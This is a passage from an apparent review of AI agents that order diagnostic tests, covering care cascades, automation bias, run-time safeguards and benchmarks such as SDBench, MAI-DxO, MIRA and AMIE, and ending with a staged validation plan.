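Doctors call this chain of follow-up a cascade of care. An odd ECG can lead to a stress test and then to a cardiac catheterization that finds nothing. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, a survey of 991 US internists, most reported cascades that had harmed patients without finding anything important and treatable. Many cascades are milder. *Prevalence and cost care cascades following low value preoperative electrocardiogram* looked at two groups of US veterans who had unnecessary tests before surgery. One group received 62 extra services per 100 patients, but the follow-up in both groups was mostly repeat tests, scans and visits.

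Raising fewer alarms can mean missing serious conditions. *A Just Standard* describes a comparison in 1,000 healthy volunteers who had research scans. When a radiologist read every scan, 179 people received an alarming finding, and 21 of them had a serious condition. When radiographers, the staff who take the scans, passed on only what worried them, false alarms fell from 158 to 13, but 16 of the 21 serious conditions went unreported. *High Prevalence of New Clinically Significant Findings in Patients With Embolic Stroke* adds that 16.9% of patients in this research said such findings harmed their emotional well-being, and 8.9% said they harmed their finances.

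If the man with chest pain has a CT scan of his arteries, it could also show a spot on his lung. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* reports that 72% of patients with an unexpected possible tumour went home directly from the emergency department, and that most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. A real tumour can go untreated if nobody follows it up. An unexpected finding can also lead to needless procedures.

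None of this evidence comes from test-ordering agents. Their training episodes end at the diagnosis, so a false alarm carries the same penalty whether it would lead to another blood test or to a biopsy. To reflect that difference, a developer can add the expected cost of follow-up to each test's price, as described earlier. A hospital can also require a second, harmless test before any invasive one and assign someone to follow up each unexpected finding.

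### Stopping before the error shows

An agent that stops testing too soon never gets the result that could have corrected its diagnosis. Suppose it diagnoses a strained muscle in the man with chest pain after one normal troponin test. If he is having an early heart attack, a second troponin test would probably have shown it, but the agent never orders one. Unless he comes back to the same hospital, his record will look like a quick, cheap and correct diagnosis.

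In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, an agent trained on outcomes alone asked fewer questions. Its average score rose but its score on high-risk cases fell, though the test set had only two such cases.

More testing does not always improve diagnosis. When Wu and Rus made their agent complete the whole work-up for every patient with abdominal pain, its diagnostic error rate rose from 28.3% with the history alone to 34.3% after all the tests. This may have happened because many of the tests had no recorded result, or because the agent interpreted the results poorly. A general instruction to order more tests would therefore be a poor safeguard. It would be better to require specific tests for specific warning signs and to tell patients which symptoms mean they should return.

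### A different hospital

A policy that is best for one group of patients can be dangerous for another, even if every test performs the same in both groups. In the two-test example, 10% of patients had the disease, and the best policy was to order test A and then order B only if A was positive. Suppose a second hospital adopts this policy, but 30% of its patients have the disease. After a negative A, the probability of disease is 5.1% instead of 1.4%. That is high enough to make B worth ordering, but the policy doesn't order it.

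| Policy at the second hospital | Missed, per 1,000 patients | False alarms, per 1,000 patients | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B only if A is positive | 43.5 | 2.8 | 6.61 |
| A, diagnose if positive, order B if negative | 1.5 | 151 | 4.43 |

The second policy is best for these patients. An agent that calculates probabilities with Bayes' rule could switch to it once someone entered the new prevalence. A neural network that learned from the first hospital's patients has the old prevalence built into its weights, so it would need retraining.

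A new laboratory method can cause similar harm. The anaemia agent described earlier made most of its mistakes on artificial patients whose results were near a cut-off, so a small shift in how a laboratory measures folate could change some diagnoses. An agent that has learned to treat a missing test as a clue may also draw the wrong conclusion where doctors order tests differently.

The best-documented failure of this kind is that of the Epic Sepsis Model, another type of clinical AI, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, about 88% of its alerts were false, and its AUROC was 0.63. Doctors who receive alerts one patient at a time would find it hard to notice a problem like this.

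The evidence from test-ordering agents is weaker. The *CDPR* model averaged 47.4% accuracy over three data sets but only 30.1% on a private one. DiagAgent had a lower average but scored 34.2% on the private set, which the paper attributes to its ordering more tests. The private set contained the hardest cases, which may explain the CDPR model's drop better than the change of setting does. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent trained to limit testing can order too few tests when cases are complicated.

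The main safeguard is to check the policy on local patients before it affects anyone's care, and to keep monitoring it after release.

### Wrong results and long queues

A single wrong result can lead to a series of unnecessary tests and treatments. *When Numbers Lie* describes a patient whose haemoglobin appeared dangerously low because of an error before the blood reached the analyser. Doctors suspected internal bleeding, gave a transfusion and passed a camera into the stomach, but found no bleeding. Their actions were reasonable given the result. The paper recommends that laboratories automatically repeat any critical result that doesn't fit the patient's other findings.

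Most test-ordering agents could not learn to repeat a test as a precaution, because in the usual model a repeat gives the same result. Even the deliberate errors in MedExAgent never changed a laboratory value. A rule outside the policy therefore has to trigger the repeat test.

An agent may also diagnose a patient too early because it doesn't account for pending tests. For example, if it treats a pending troponin test as one that nobody ordered, it may commit to a diagnosis an hour before the result arrives. To prevent this, a hospital can keep a list of pending tests and block any final diagnosis while an important result is outstanding.

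Orders for different patients can also compete for the same scanner. Suppose a scanner can handle an average of four patients an hour, and an average of three arrive each hour. If arrivals and scan times vary randomly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 45 minutes. If an agent orders a fifth more scans, the average wait triples to two and a quarter hours. Training an agent on one patient at a time doesn't penalize it for the delays it causes other patients.

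The closest evidence comes from *Modelled impact of a multi-cancer early detection screening programme*, which estimates that testing a million people in England would lead to 13,180 extra CT scans, 10,760 of them because of false positives. This would add only 0.16% to the country's CT scans, but a busy emergency department has much less room for extra work. A hospital could include the current waiting time in the policy's penalty for ordering a test and always let urgent patients go first.

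### Harm that falls on some patients more than others

A low overall rate of harm can hide a high rate in one group. *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* provides direct evidence of this from a reinforcement-learning agent, though only with simulated patients. The agent learns by PPO, using the case text and physiological measurements as its state, and a mask removes actions that are not clinically feasible. The agent took 75% of the clinically indicated actions and avoided over 96% of the harmful ones, but was less safe in geriatric cases.

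The researchers link this difference to the agent's cautious checklist strategy, which favoured completeness over efficiency. That would make sense in real patients, because an extra procedure is often riskier for older people and tests often find more abnormalities in them. A frail patient may be safer with fewer tests. But this is only a possible explanation, and confirming it would require separating the effect of age from that of case difficulty in the simulation.

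Averages make it easy to overlook poor performance in a small group of patients. For example, if one patient in ten is elderly and the agent avoids 80% of harmful actions in that group and 97.8% in everyone else, it avoids 96% overall.

The training target can also lead an agent to treat groups unequally. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few of them. When the auditors simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test-ordering agent could repeat this error if doctors had tested one group less often. The records would contain fewer diagnoses for that group, and the agent could learn that its members rarely need the test.

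To find these problems, researchers have to report missed diseases, false alarms and complications separately for each group. They also need enough patients in each group, which usually means recruiting more from the smaller ones. Age, sex and ethnicity are obvious ways to group patients, but kidney disease or frailty may matter more for a policy that orders contrast scans and biopsies.

### Clinicians who accept a poor suggestion

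Hospitals often plan to have a clinician review an agent's suggestions, but this protects patients only if the clinician notices the bad ones. Several experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either normal ChatGPT advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro had 13 family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with live AI suggestions. Sánchez also reviews two studies of mammogram readers. The table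 compares the doctors' performance with and without the faulty AI output.

| Experiment | Measure | Comparison | With faulty AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Correct ratings | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Correct ratings | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms with cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Six written cases, 44 doctors | Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
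| Simulated consultations, 13 doctors | Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnosis | 38.8% | 55.8% |

The trial with written cases is the most relevant to test ordering, because its score included the quality of the next diagnostic steps that doctors recommended. After adjustment, the doctors who received flawed advice scored 14 points lower. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if those errors caused the whole difference, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

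The mammogram figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. In the first study, the AI was fake and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would. The second study had ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors. It still suggests that doctors look less carefully when an AI flags nothing, so an agent that fails to suggest a CT scan could make a doctor less likely to think of one.

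In the consultation study, AI assistance raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. Doctors also agreed with wrong suggestions more often, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the AI may have seemed more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author was affiliated with the system's maker.

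Experience alone may not correct the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a drug. The outcomes showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

Some evidence also points against a large effect in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and the notes showed no significant difference in test ordering. But that chatbot helped patients move from primary care to a specialist, and the comparison did not test what doctors do when a suggestion is wrong.

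Doctors may also follow an agent to protect themselves. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries in the US. When an AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, more than when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the share was 78.7%. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after learning how often the AI was wrong. The lead researcher worries that doctors will order extra scans to avoid lawsuits, though Sánchez calls this an untested hypothesis.

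Relying on an agent could also leave doctors out of practice. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those six months could explain the drop, and nobody has shown the same effect for test ordering. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, as saying, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

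Some precautions are still reasonable. Doctors can write down a likely diagnosis and the next test before seeing the agent's suggestion, then record why they accepted or rejected it. Hospitals can schedule regular work without the agent. Sánchez also proposes tracking how often doctors override the AI and how well they perform without it, but researchers have not yet validated either as a measure of safety.

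### When the records come from the agent itself

Once an agent guides care, its choices determine which test results enter the records. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* points out that tests are missing from diagnostic records because clinicians decided they were not indicated. Under an agent, they would be missing because the policy skipped them. Doctors differ in what they order, so some patients get the unusual tests that an evaluation needs, but a single policy that always makes the same choice removes this variation.

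The result can be an extreme form of the verification bias described earlier. Suppose a hospital adopts the policy of ordering test A, then test B only if A is positive, and records the disease only when B is positive. Test A misses the disease in 10 of every 1,000 patients. These patients never get test B, so their disease goes unrecorded and A appears to have a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%.

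If a faulty batch lowered A's true sensitivity to 70%, its apparent sensitivity would stay at 100%, while recorded cases would fall from about 89 to 70 per 1,000. The disease would seem to have become less common, and an agent retrained on these data would have even less reason to order B after a negative A.

The evidence for this danger is reasoning about how the records are created, not a measured case in a hospital that uses such an agent.

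One remedy is to order the skipped test for a small random sample of patients. In the example, giving B to 5% of patients with a negative A would raise the average cost by only 0.11. Among 10,000 patients, 365 would get the extra test and about five of them would have the disease. Because the hospital set the sampling rate, it could multiply the five cases by 20 to estimate that A misses about 100 patients in total. Random testing is suitable for a blood test but not for a risky test such as angiography, where the hospital would instead have to follow up patients after they leave. The hospital should also record which orders came from the agent, so that later researchers can separate them from doctors' decisions.

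### Safeguards during a work-up

A run-time safeguard checks the agent's choice before anyone acts on it. The safeguard is separate from the learned policy, so it does not depend on the reward having trained the agent to behave correctly.

The simplest version bars certain actions. A program gives each possible action a in state s a value m of 1 if the rules allow it and 0 if they do not, then rescales the policy's probabilities:

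π_masked(a | s) = m(a, s) × π(a | s) ÷ Σ m(b, s) × π(b | s), summed over all actions b

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 50% to ordering a contrast CT scan, 30% to ordering an ultrasound and 20% to stopping. If the patient has severe kidney failure, a safety rule might bar the CT scan. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 100% raises the ultrasound to 60% and stopping to 40%. The rule prevents harm from the scan but doubles the chance that the agent will make a diagnosis without further tests, so developers also need rules about when the agent may stop.

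*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* applied a mask to a learned policy for treatment after a stroke. About 6% of the policy's choices broke a clinical rule, such as by giving an anticoagulant to someone with bleeding in the brain, and the mask corrected all of them. If the rules barred every action, the program chose a conservative fallback. But two other rules, including one about drug allergies, had no effect because the registry lacked the necessary data. A rule about kidney failure would also have no effect if nobody had measured the patient's kidney function. It is safer to bar the contrast scan until that result is available, except in emergencies.

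The same mask can make a test mandatory. For a patient with chest pain, it can block every diagnosis until the ECG and troponin results are back, and require a second troponin test if the symptoms began less than three hours before the first. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar principle to scoring language models, where good performance elsewhere cannot make up for a critical safety failure. The rules should still be narrow, because requiring a test for every patient with a vague symptom would bring back the 50 false alarms per 1,000.

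*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a check of this kind in real clinics, although there the AI reviews the clinician's orders. It shows a red warning when an essential test is missing or an order is clearly inappropriate, and a yellow warning for borderline cases, including a missing test that patients would normally get at a larger hospital. A hospital could check an agent's orders the same way, preferably with a separate system that does not make the same mistakes as the agent.

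Another safeguard is to hand uncertain cases to a clinician. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, train five Q-networks and measure their disagreement as the standard deviation of their values divided by the mean. If the five values for an action are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, this ratio is about 0.02. If they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, it is about 0.58, and the system would be much more likely to refer the case to an expert. The method can detect unfamiliar cases, but five networks trained on the same flawed records may all give the same wrong answer.

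Some uncertainty scores detect wrong diagnoses much better than others. Wu and Rus trained a separate model to predict when their agent's diagnosis was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the probability the agent gave its leading diagnosis. The agent's own stop score was little better than chance. The separate model did worse when the researchers removed diagnostic terms from the notes, so its predictions relied partly on those terms. The complete stopping rule met its targets for errors and coverage in only six of 20 different splits of the development data. A hospital would need to test such a rule on its own patients before relying on it.

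Deferral also takes up clinicians' time. *TrustMed-RL* treats indiscriminate deferral as a failure to look for in the agent's logs, alongside missed evidence and invalid requests. An agent that refers nearly every patient is safe only if clinicians can see them all and see the urgent cases first.

Finally, a hospital can require a clinician to approve any invasive test. *GraphDx* (2026) uses a language model to label each test's invasiveness as low, moderate or high, and a hospital could use such labels to decide which orders need approval. Blood tests and X-rays are labeled low, while tests that use a catheter or contrast dye are labeled moderate. The labels are approximate, so clinicians should check them. They also describe only the test itself. A cancer blood test would be labeled low even though, in PATHFINDER 2, most people who had a work-up after a positive result went on to an invasive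 procedure. Approval rules should also cover tests that often lead to invasive follow-up. The clinician should review the patient's results and form an opinion before seeing the agent's proposed order.

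## How have such agents done against doctors and with patients?

The best-known comparisons between these agents and doctors are simulations, and most use general-purpose language models instructed to order tests. Google has also tried a conversational system with real clinic patients, but it took medical histories and ordered no tests.

### Turning a published case into an exercise

The most prominent of these simulations is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Microsoft researchers introduced in the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They built it from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

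The participant, a doctor or a program, first reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, respiratory failure and cloudy areas on his lung images. The participant can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order a test, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper answers each request. It has the full published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It reports a scan only if the participant has ordered it, does not interpret results, and refuses vague orders such as "blood work".

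Participants often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these tests were unavailable, which hinted that the participant was on the wrong track, much as a refused test does in hospital records. The researchers therefore had it make up results consistent with the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

One such result redirected a work-up. Microsoft's system first ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the most likely diagnosis for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. It ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4, which the published case did not report, and the Gatekeeper generated a normal value of 62 mg/dL. The system then moved that disease to third place, put the rare disorder Erdheim-Chester disease first, and ordered a biopsy.

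A fair objection is that when the Gatekeeper generates a result, nobody knows what the real test would have shown. The researchers respond that physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and generated, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence against leaks, but it doesn't show whether generated results are normal or abnormal as often as real ones, a weakness of simulators discussed earlier.

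Another language model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means treatment would be largely the same. Physicians graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five. In four of those, the Judge's score was too strict.

### How SDBench prices a work-up

SDBench also estimates what each work-up would cost. Questions and physical examination count as a visit, which costs $300 and ends when the participant orders a test. Asking questions, ordering tests and then asking more questions therefore costs $600 plus the price of the tests. A program translates each order into US billing codes and looks up the prices in a large health system's 2023 price list. It found a matching code for over 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest.

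The researchers use money as a rough stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time. They acknowledge that an agent used in practice would have to consider those separately, along with the patient's risk factors and which tests are available locally.

### One model in five roles

Microsoft's own system for this benchmark is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It instructs a single language model to play five doctors:

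- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones of little use.
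- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a simulated debate, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. It can commit to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. The language model estimates the probabilities itself, whereas the agents in the two-test example calculated theirs from known sensitivities and specificities.

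One version of the system estimates the price of each test before ordering it, keeps track of the total and can cancel tests. Another runs several panels separately and has a further panel choose the final diagnosis. Its cost includes the tests from every run, with duplicates counted once.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning and ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests. It got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. It then ordered a blood test that confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795.

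DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, describes a similar case from the newer version of the study. A patient had leg weakness, repeated falls, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disease and gave a vague explanation combining several causes. With the panel, it connected the bleeding gums to the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers selected both examples, so these cases don't show how often the panel helps.

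### Doctors with and without reference books

For the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors from the US and UK tried the 56 most recent cases. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. On average, the doctors diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, using o3, reached 85.5%. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) presented this as more than four times the accuracy of experienced physicians.

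The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. The researchers barred online sources because the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also add AI-generated summaries, which would have made the comparison between doctors and AI less clear.

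The version published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 addressed part of this criticism by also testing doctors who could use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, compared with 22% without them.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% at $2,963 | 22% |
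| Doctors with references | Not tested | 36% at $4,725 |
| Language model alone | 78.6% at $7,850 (o3) | 78.9% at $8,409 (GPT-5) |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% at $4,735 | 83.2% at $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% at $2,396 | 80.9% at $2,241 |

*Accuracy and average estimated cost per case on the journal cases.*

Letting the doctors use references narrowed the gap between them and MAI-DxO by about a quarter, from 61 percentage points to 47. The restriction had therefore made the doctors look worse, but it doesn't explain most of the gap.

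The doctors and MAI-DxO worked under other different conditions in the 2025 comparison. The doctors made one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could order up to three tests at once. When the researchers made MAI-DxO work one step at a time on the same 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, so ordering several tests at once had not helped it. The doctors also spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Doctors would probably spend longer on a real patient with such a puzzling illness.

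The doctors were not specialists working together on difficult cases, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes, and this is the most important remaining difference. The researchers argue in the preprint that no single doctor can be expected to master such a wide range of diseases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The team is the relevant comparison for a patient in a large hospital, where a generalist would refer cases like these. The existing comparison is more informative about remote clinics with nobody to refer to, a setting the researchers also mention.

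### From rare diseases to emergency admissions

Another criticism is that SDBench measures skill at recognising rare diseases, when most patients have common ones. The researchers acknowledge that none of the journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. An agent could do well on these cases by always testing until it found something unusual, but that habit would harm the man with chest pain if he had only a strained muscle.

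The *Science* paper added 325 emergency cases more typical of ordinary practice. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, compared with 47% for the doctors. Its lead was smaller than on the journal cases but still large, so its advantage is not confined to rare diseases.

These cases only partly address the criticism about false alarms. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, describes them as emergency admissions. Patients whom doctors admit are sicker on average than those they send home, and needless tests are most likely to cause false alarms among those who could have gone home. A fuller test would include many patients with nothing seriously wrong.

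### What a prompted system shows about reward training

According to the preprint, MAI-DxO prompts a language model and organises its outputs without updating the model's weights. It therefore did not learn its test-ordering policy by reinforcement learning.

The 2026 version appears to be built in the same way, since one existing model still plays all five roles. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft tried the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Because the panel works with so many companies' models, it is a set of instructions that a developer can move from one model to another. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

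Most of the diagnostic skill came from the underlying model. In the preprint, with a basic prompt, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 49.3% of the journal cases and o3 78.6%, a difference of 29 points. Adding the panel to o3, without a budget, raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the *Science* paper, the panel raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.3 points, or about 13 of the 304 cases. The panel helped weaker models more.

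The panel had a larger effect on spending, cutting GPT-5's average cost by about a third to $5,430, though this was still more than the doctors with references spent. Adding a budget brought the cost down to $2,241, less than half of what those doctors spent, and lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. So a developer can use instructions and price estimates to get a model to order fewer tests, without training it on a cost penalty.

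These results set a high standard for reward-trained agents. A developer who trains a small model to order tests should compare it with both a well-instructed, strong general model and the same small model before training. In the *TrustMed-RL* experiments described earlier, GPT-5 was 17 points more accurate than the best reward-trained agent, though the trained model was probably much smaller and would be easier for a hospital to run on its own computers.

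MAI-DxO's results are much less informative about the dangers of reward training. Murphy and Saenz's outcome-only agent learned to ask fewer questions because each question had a penalty. MAI-DxO did not learn to order tests this way, so its success is not evidence that reward-trained agents avoid premature commitment. MAI-DxO can also commit too early for other reasons, such as the language model's tendency to settle on its first impression, which Dr. Challenger is meant to counter.

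Researchers may soon be able to compare the two approaches directly, because Microsoft plans to release SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator. One candidate is the 7-billion-parameter model in *DxDirector*, which was designed to run a whole work-up from a patient's vague first complaint. Every system would need the same rules, because when a model stops depends partly on what the simulator returns and how many turns it allows, as Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*. They examined whether an early message that no test information was available was associated with reaching the turn limit, using conversations from seven models on 957 case reports.

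### MIRA in a simulated hospital

SDBench cases are text puzzles, but a hospital agent would have to work inside a record system. A team led by Jakob Kather at the Technical University of Dresden built an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) to do this and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA works in a sealed copy of an electronic record system, so its orders never reach a real patient.

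MIRA has 11 tools and can choose among more than 85,000 actions. Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that it can ask for the patient's history and examination results, order blood tests, cultures and scans, prescribe drugs, request surgery, and decide whether to admit the patient. A second AI agent plays the patient. The Decoder reports that this agent shares only information from the actual medical record, which comes from MIMIC-IV, the database that DiagGym's developers also used.

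According to The Decoder, the team tested MIRA on more than 500 real emergency cases and compared its results with physicians' results. TU Dresden (2026) reports that MIRA was more accurate than the physician groups and that its treatment decisions were safe and followed guidelines.

One group of physicians had four board-certified doctors, and the other had two board-certified doctors and two residents, who are still in training. The mixed group did worse on every task, so an AI's lead over "doctors" depends on which doctors the researchers recruit. With only four people in each group, one unusually good or bad doctor could also change the result noticeably.

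MIRA, like MAI-DxO, is built on a general-purpose model. *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports that the model is GPT-4o and that MIRA's overall accuracy in the comparison was 87.8%. GPT-4o with a basic prompt solved only 49.3% of the journal cases in SDBench. MIRA's tools and instructions may account for some of the difference, but its cases were also probably much easier. An accuracy figure for one of these agents therefore means little without a description of the patients.

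*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a later system that adapts MIRA to models a hospital can run on its own computers. The agent requests laboratory values, radiology reports and other findings one step at a time, then submits a single diagnosis with its reasoning. The developers removed MIRA's separate planning tool because these models can handle less text at once. Running the agent locally would make it easier to keep patient data inside the hospital, but the agent would still need to be tested on that hospital's patients.

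MIRA's simulation used real cases, but it was retrospective. The patients had already received their care, so no test order could harm or help them. Like other stored records, theirs had no results for tests that nobody ordered.

### Ninety-eight patients in a clinic

Some studies have come closer to ordinary care without letting the AI choose tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model made a diagnosis at three points between triage and admission, using only the information that doctors had at the time. Overall, it did better than two experienced physicians. Because the doctors treating the patients had already chosen the tests, the study measured how well the model interpreted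 results.

Google worked with the same hospital to try its conversational system, AMIE, with patients who had upcoming clinic appointments. Before the visit, each patient typed answers from home to AMIE's questions about symptoms and medical history. The clinic doctor could read the conversation or a summary before seeing the patient. A physician supervised every conversation as it happened.

Ninety-eight patients completed both the conversation and the visit, and the supervisors did not have to stop any conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but zero events in 98 patients does not mean that the risk is zero. If each conversation has a probability p of needing a safety stop, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − p)^98. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

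(1 − p)^98 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 0.030, or 3%

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. Here, 3 ÷ 98 is 3.1%, close to the exact answer. The earlier requirement of 59 patients to show a miss rate below 5% comes from the same calculation.

A true rate of 3% would mean about 300 safety stops in 10,000 conversations. Google would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble those in the study, who were well enough to type answers at home before a scheduled appointment.

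A safety stop also covers only dangers that a supervisor can recognise during the conversation. If AMIE failed to ask about a symptom and the clinic doctor also missed it, the harm might appear weeks later. The study tested history-taking, so it provides no evidence about the harms of test ordering, such as a biopsy after a false alarm or a diagnosis made before the second troponin result.

Microsoft now plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess too, although EconoTimes reports that the company has not given a start date. Patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. DoNews reports that one aim is to see whether the system can help with triage by identifying the patients who need care most urgently.

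The planned MAI-DxO study will improve on tests that use published cases, because live patients forget details, describe symptoms unclearly and often turn out to have nothing serious. But much of the evidence will then come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. The MIMIC-IV records also come from there, so MIRA's cases, the OpenAI comparison, the AMIE study and the MAI-DxO study all involve that hospital. Good results there might not carry over to hospitals with different patients, laboratories and testing practices.

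MAI-DxO and MIRA have so far chosen tests only in simulations. Comparing MAI-DxO's assessments of live patients with physicians' assessments will show where the two disagree, but researchers would have to let the system's orders affect care to learn whether patients do better when it chooses their tests.

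## What validation should come before clinical use?

Researchers can limit the danger of letting an agent's orders affect care by exposing patients to the agent gradually, over a series of studies. Before each study, they should decide what result would stop them from going further.

| Stage | Question it answers | What it cannot answer | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests in simulation | Does the agent fail in situations that developers can foresee? | How often it would fail with real patients | It repeatedly misses one kind of emergency |
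| Retrospective evaluation | How would the policy probably have done with past patients? | What tests that nobody ordered would have shown | It appears to miss more serious disease than the doctors did |
| Testing at other hospitals | Does its performance carry over to other patients and laboratories? | How staff would respond to it | It misses clearly more disease at any hospital |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | What its extra tests would have found | It would too often have skipped tests that revealed dangerous disease |
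| Supervised suggestions | Do clinicians use its suggestions well? | Whether patients do better | Clinicians accept dangerous suggestions, or one causes serious harm |
| Randomised trial | Are patients at least as safe as with usual care? | Very rare harms, or the safety of later versions | Missed diagnoses cross a limit fixed in advance |

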